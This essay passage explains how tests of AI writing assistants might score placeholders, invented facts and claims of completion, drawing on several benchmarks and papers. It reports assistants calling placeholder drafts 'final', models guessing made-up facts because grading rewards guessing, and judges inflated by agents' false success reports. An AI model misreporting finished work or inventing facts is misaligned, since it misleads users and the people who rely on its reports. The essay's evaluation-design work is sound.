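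The model looked at its own pages in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its win rate against the professionals rose by five percentage points. But the prompt also contained many other formatting rules, so nobody can tell how much the search for blank pages contributed. The instruction to admit unsolved parts is even harder to assess, because an expert who prefers a finished-looking document might mark the model down for obeying it.

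Because expert time is expensive, a test could also measure a draft's usability by how much time it saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and that checking the model's attempt took 109. They assumed that if the attempt wasn't good enough, the professional would redo the whole task. On that assumption, trying GPT-5 first made the work only about 1.12 times as fast. This is too harsh on a draft with one marked blank, since people would fill in a landlord's missing name rather than rewrite the letter. Researchers could instead time how long people take to make each draft ready to send. A bracketed name would add seconds, an unwritten section perhaps half an hour, and an invented date however long it takes to notice it and look up the right one.

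### Scoring what the assistant says about its work

None of these measures covers whether the chatbot claims the document is finished. If the chatbot had told Joan that her letter was unfinished, the letter would be no more complete, but she would be much less likely to mail it.

In June 2026, a user of OpenAI's forum posted a complaint called *When “Generate the Final Deliverable” Produces Placeholder Output Instead*. The user had given an assistant an existing proposal and a logo, and wanted a 15-page version to send to a client. According to the post, the assistant repeatedly announced a "final" document but delivered outlines, text dumps and "placeholder PDFs". When challenged, it said that it had no photographs or brand guidelines. The user would have been happy with the strongest version possible from the available materials, with marked placeholders for photographs. They were annoyed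 that the assistant admitted the limitations only after calling the document finished.

This is one user's account, and the post doesn't name the model or include the conversation, so the requests may have been less clear than the user remembers. But in GDPval, a controlled test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 also often promised deliverables and then didn't provide them.

The agents in DRAFT-Bench handled one unfinished assignment better. The client wanted a revised image for social media stories. Neither Astra nor Claude produced one, but both said so in their final messages and asked the client for a decision. The judge flagged both runs anyway. It never saw those messages, so an agent that denied the gap would have received the same score.

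Pan and Wang kept the agents' statements from the judge because such statements can inflate the score. In an earlier version of the test, they deleted the image files from a finished assignment but left the agent's report of success in place, and the judge still gave it 5 out of 5. A replacement judge that saw only the files and facts collected about them independently gave it zero. Graders should therefore judge the work first, then the agent's claim about it separately.

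DRAFT-Bench has no rate of false completion claims, because nobody checked which messages contained one. Anyone who calculates this rate will have to choose a denominator. Suppose an assistant writes 100 documents and finishes 70 of them, but says that 90 are finished, including all 70 that are. Of its 90 claims, 20 are false, or 22%, and a user who reads "ready to send" needs to know this figure. But the assistant also made a false claim about 20 of the 30 unfinished documents, or 67%. This second figure is better for comparing assistants, because a more capable assistant with fewer unfinished documents could lower the first figure without being more honest.

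Admitting that a document is unfinished shouldn't earn an assistant full marks for the work. The client still has no image, and a designer should judge whether the agents were right to stop and ask. Sometimes, though, the test is at fault. In another DRAFT-Bench assignment, the scripted client wanted to keep "version 2" of a gift box that neither agent had made. Under the original grading rules, Astra scored between 40 and 70, and an older OpenAI model scored between 64 and 94. (The scores are ranges because the judge couldn't assess some parts.) Under new rules that didn't penalize the agents for the missing version, both models scored between 60 and 100 for the same files.

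### When does a guess pay?

Suppose a document needs a fact that the assistant doesn't have for certain. A test gives 1 point for filling in the right fact, *s* points for a placeholder, and takes away *c* points for filling in a wrong one. The assistant thinks its best guess has a probability *p* of being right. On average, a guess then earns

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

and a placeholder earns s. The guess is the better bet if p(1 + c) − c is greater than s, which means

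p > (s + c) / (1 + c)

The simplest grading gives a point for a correct fact and nothing for anything else, so s and c are both zero and the threshold is zero. Any guess with a chance of being right then has a higher expected score than a placeholder. With half a point for a placeholder and a penalty of one point for a wrong fact, the threshold is 1.5/2, or 75%.

| Credit for a placeholder (s) | Penalty for a wrong fact (c) | Guess if the chance of being right is above |
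|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% |
| 0 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 95% |

A chatbot's guesses at the move-out date in the made-up lease notices were right 60% of the time. Under the simplest grading, guessing on 100 notices earns 60 points and leaving blanks earns none. Under the rule in the fourth row, guessing earns 60 − 40 = 20 points and leaving blanks earns 50. The second result matches the experience of the users who read their drafts much better, because they sent out far more wrong dates than forgotten blanks.

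Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary grading rewards guessing. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They attribute this to developers tuning models to do well on tests, most of which treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer. On such tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined, including IFEval, gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale might still rate such an answer below one with made-up details.

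Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, and give zero for "I don't know". This is the same rule with s = 0, since setting c = t/(1 − t) makes c/(1 + c) equal t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, evidently a slip, since that would make the threshold 67%.) OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article for general readers, recommends a heavier penalty for confident errors and partial credit for expressing uncertainty, which means raising s above zero.

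The fourth and fifth rows of the table have the same threshold, and they are the same rule for an assistant choosing between a guess and a blank. Subtracting half a point from each score in the fourth row and doubling the result turns 1, 0.5 and −1 into 1, 0 and −3. The rows differ only when the assistant has another option that scores zero, such as leaving the fact out without saying so. A marked blank then scores the same as a silent omission if s = 0, but half a point more if s = 0.5, as it should when the document needs the fact.

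The right values depend on the document, so c should be large for a lease notice and zero for a short story. A blank that the user can fill in from memory should score higher than one that would take an afternoon's research. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to the real harm in every case, and argue that even a somewhat arbitrary threshold is fair if the instructions state it. For example, a student who knows that a wrong answer loses three points can decide whether to guess.

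Models can learn to follow such instructions, at least on short questions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with four billion parameters on math and general knowledge questions, with a different target in each prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model went from declining about 19% of questions to declining about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

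An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed because the training software cancelled out the penalty. For each question, the software took the scores of several answers, subtracted their average and divided by their spread (the standard deviation). If half the answers are right and half are wrong, a penalty of 1 gives scores of 1 and −1. Their average is 0 and their spread is 1, so they don't change. A penalty of 9 gives scores of 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a spread of 5, so they also become 1 and −1. The model was therefore trained on the same scores under either penalty. He and colleagues removed the division, and gradually scaled down the scores for high targets to keep the training stable. A developer who adds credit for placeholders to a training score should check that the subtraction and division don't cancel it out.

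### The landlord letter, scored twice

To apply the rule to a whole document, a grader first needs a list of the facts and parts that the request calls for. Joan's letter needs four: the date the boiler failed, the date of her email, the landlord's name, and the rent reduction with its arithmetic. Each can earn points as follows:

- 1 point if it is present and correct.
- 0.5 points for a placeholder, but only if the request doesn't supply the fact.
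- 0 points if it is missing, if the letter only promises it, or if there is a placeholder for something the request does supply.
- −1 point if it is wrong or invented.

The letter doesn't need the date of the phone call, so the date should be scored by a different rule. DoGBench has a suitable one for content that an update shouldn't contain. A response earns nothing for leaving such content out and loses a point for including it. Under this rule, marking the date as missing or omitting it scores 0, and inventing one scores −1.

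A test can give the assistant two versions of Joan's request. The first is her original, which doesn't name her landlord. The second is identical except that it adds "My landlord is Ms. Alvarez."

| Letter | Name not in the request | Name in the request |
|---|---|---|
| The original, with a bracketed name and a promise about the rent | 2.5 | 2 |
| The smooth one, with "Mr. Henderson", "November 5" and a vague paragraph about the rent | 0 | 0 |
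| One with a bracketed name and the full calculation | 3.5 | 3 |
| One with "Ms. Alvarez" and the full calculation | 4, by a lucky guess | 4 |

The original letter scores half a point lower in the second column, although its text is identical, because in that case the assistant overlooked a name it had. The promise about the rent scores zero in both columns.

The smooth letter, which would pass every pattern check, comes last by a wide margin. Under the simplest grading, with no penalties and no credit for placeholders, it would score 2 in the first column, the same as the original. A grader who also gave points for a polished appearance would rank it above the original.

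The best an assistant can do in the first column without luck is 3.5, so the two columns need separate averages. The most informative result is how the assistant's behavior changes between them. For the name alone, an assistant that leaves a bracket when it has to and uses the name when it can earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points for the pair. One that always leaves a bracket earns 0.5. One that uses the name when it has it and otherwise makes one up earns 1 − 1 = 0. The first and third assistants would score the same on a test with only complete requests, as would the first and second on a test with only incomplete ones.

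The weakness of adding up points is that the original letter gets 2.5 out of 4, or 63%, even though it leaves out how much money Joan wants. DoGBench limits this kind of averaging by capping the score at 60 out of 100 if any one defect is serious enough to send the work back. But the cap would lower this letter's score by less than three points.

EverydayBench has a stricter rule. A judge grades each part of the work from 1 to 5, and the work passes only if the weighted average is at least 85% and no part gets less than 3. A report with nine perfect parts and one missing part fails, whatever its average, and so would Joan's letter. Only 32.3% of the 1,771 runs passed, and the pass rate for the two best configurations was 54.5%.

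A strict minimum works badly when the document needs a fact that nobody gave the assistant. If a placeholder counted as a missing part, a letter with the full calculation and "[Landlord's Name]" would fail just as the original does. The minimum should therefore apply only to the parts that the assistant could have written. A claim that the letter is complete needs a separate rule. It would be reasonable to fail any letter that the assistant wrongly presents as ready to send, whatever its score, because correct arithmetic doesn't make up for sending the landlord a letter with a placeholder in it.

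### Does credit for placeholders reward idleness?

A developer might reasonably worry that if blanks earn points, models will learn to answer every request with a form to fill in, because models respond to what graders reward.

The rule gives an assistant little reason to leave a blank when it knows the fact. With s = 0.5 and c = 1, an assistant that is 95% sure of a date earns 0.9 points on average by writing it and 0.5 by leaving a blank. When the fact is in the request, a blank earns nothing. A letter with all four items in brackets would score 0.5 out of 4 if Joan hadn't given the landlord's name, and zero if she had. The unwritten rent section, the lazy part of the original letter, earns nothing either way.

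The worry is justified if the credit is too generous. With s = 0.9 and c = 1, the threshold is 95%, so an assistant that is 90% sure should leave a blank, which is too cautious for most letters. The worry is also justified when the assistant could easily find the missing fact. If it has a search tool and the request mentions a well-known company, the grader should count "[Company Address]" as a failure, just as if the request had included the address.

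DoGBench faced a similar problem, because in 87 of its 292 cases the manual needed no change and the right response was to do nothing. An agent that never did anything would get all of those right. To prevent that from paying, the benchmark combines the average quality of an agent's updates, D, with the share of unnecessary updates it correctly refrained from, N:

score = 2DN / (D + N)

An agent that never updates scores zero because its D is zero, even though its N is perfect. An agent that always updates also scores zero. In the results, updating too often lowered scores more than updating too rarely. GPT-5.5 had the second-best D, at 42.0, but it refrained from updating in only 28.6% of the cases where it should have, and it came last of seven with a score of 34.0. Qwen3.8 Max came first with a score of 47.3, from a D of only 34.1 and an N of 77.1. A test of writing assistants could use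 the same formula, with D for letters whose requests are complete and N for correctly marked blanks in the others.

The effect of training a model on such scores is less certain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. That is encouraging, and the moderate size of the rewards fits the arithmetic. But those models answered questions, where declining means giving no answer at all. A model writing a letter can leave a blank for one fact it doesn't know and still write the rest thoroughly.

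Test designers should try to cheat their own test before they publish it. EvoCowork's researchers ran their graders on empty folders, which should have scored zero, but the graders for seven document tasks and 15 spreadsheet tasks gave some credit. One document grader awarded 25% of the marks, partly because the empty folder contained no placeholders. A test should award marks for the absence of placeholders only when there is a document to check.

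The designers should also submit a letter with too many blanks to the grader. If the grader gave half a point for every bracket it found, as a checker built on IFEval's rule might, an assistant could raise its score by adding "[Building Manager's Name]" and "[Unit Size]" to a letter that needs neither. The list of items has to come from the request, and a bracket not on it should earn nothing.
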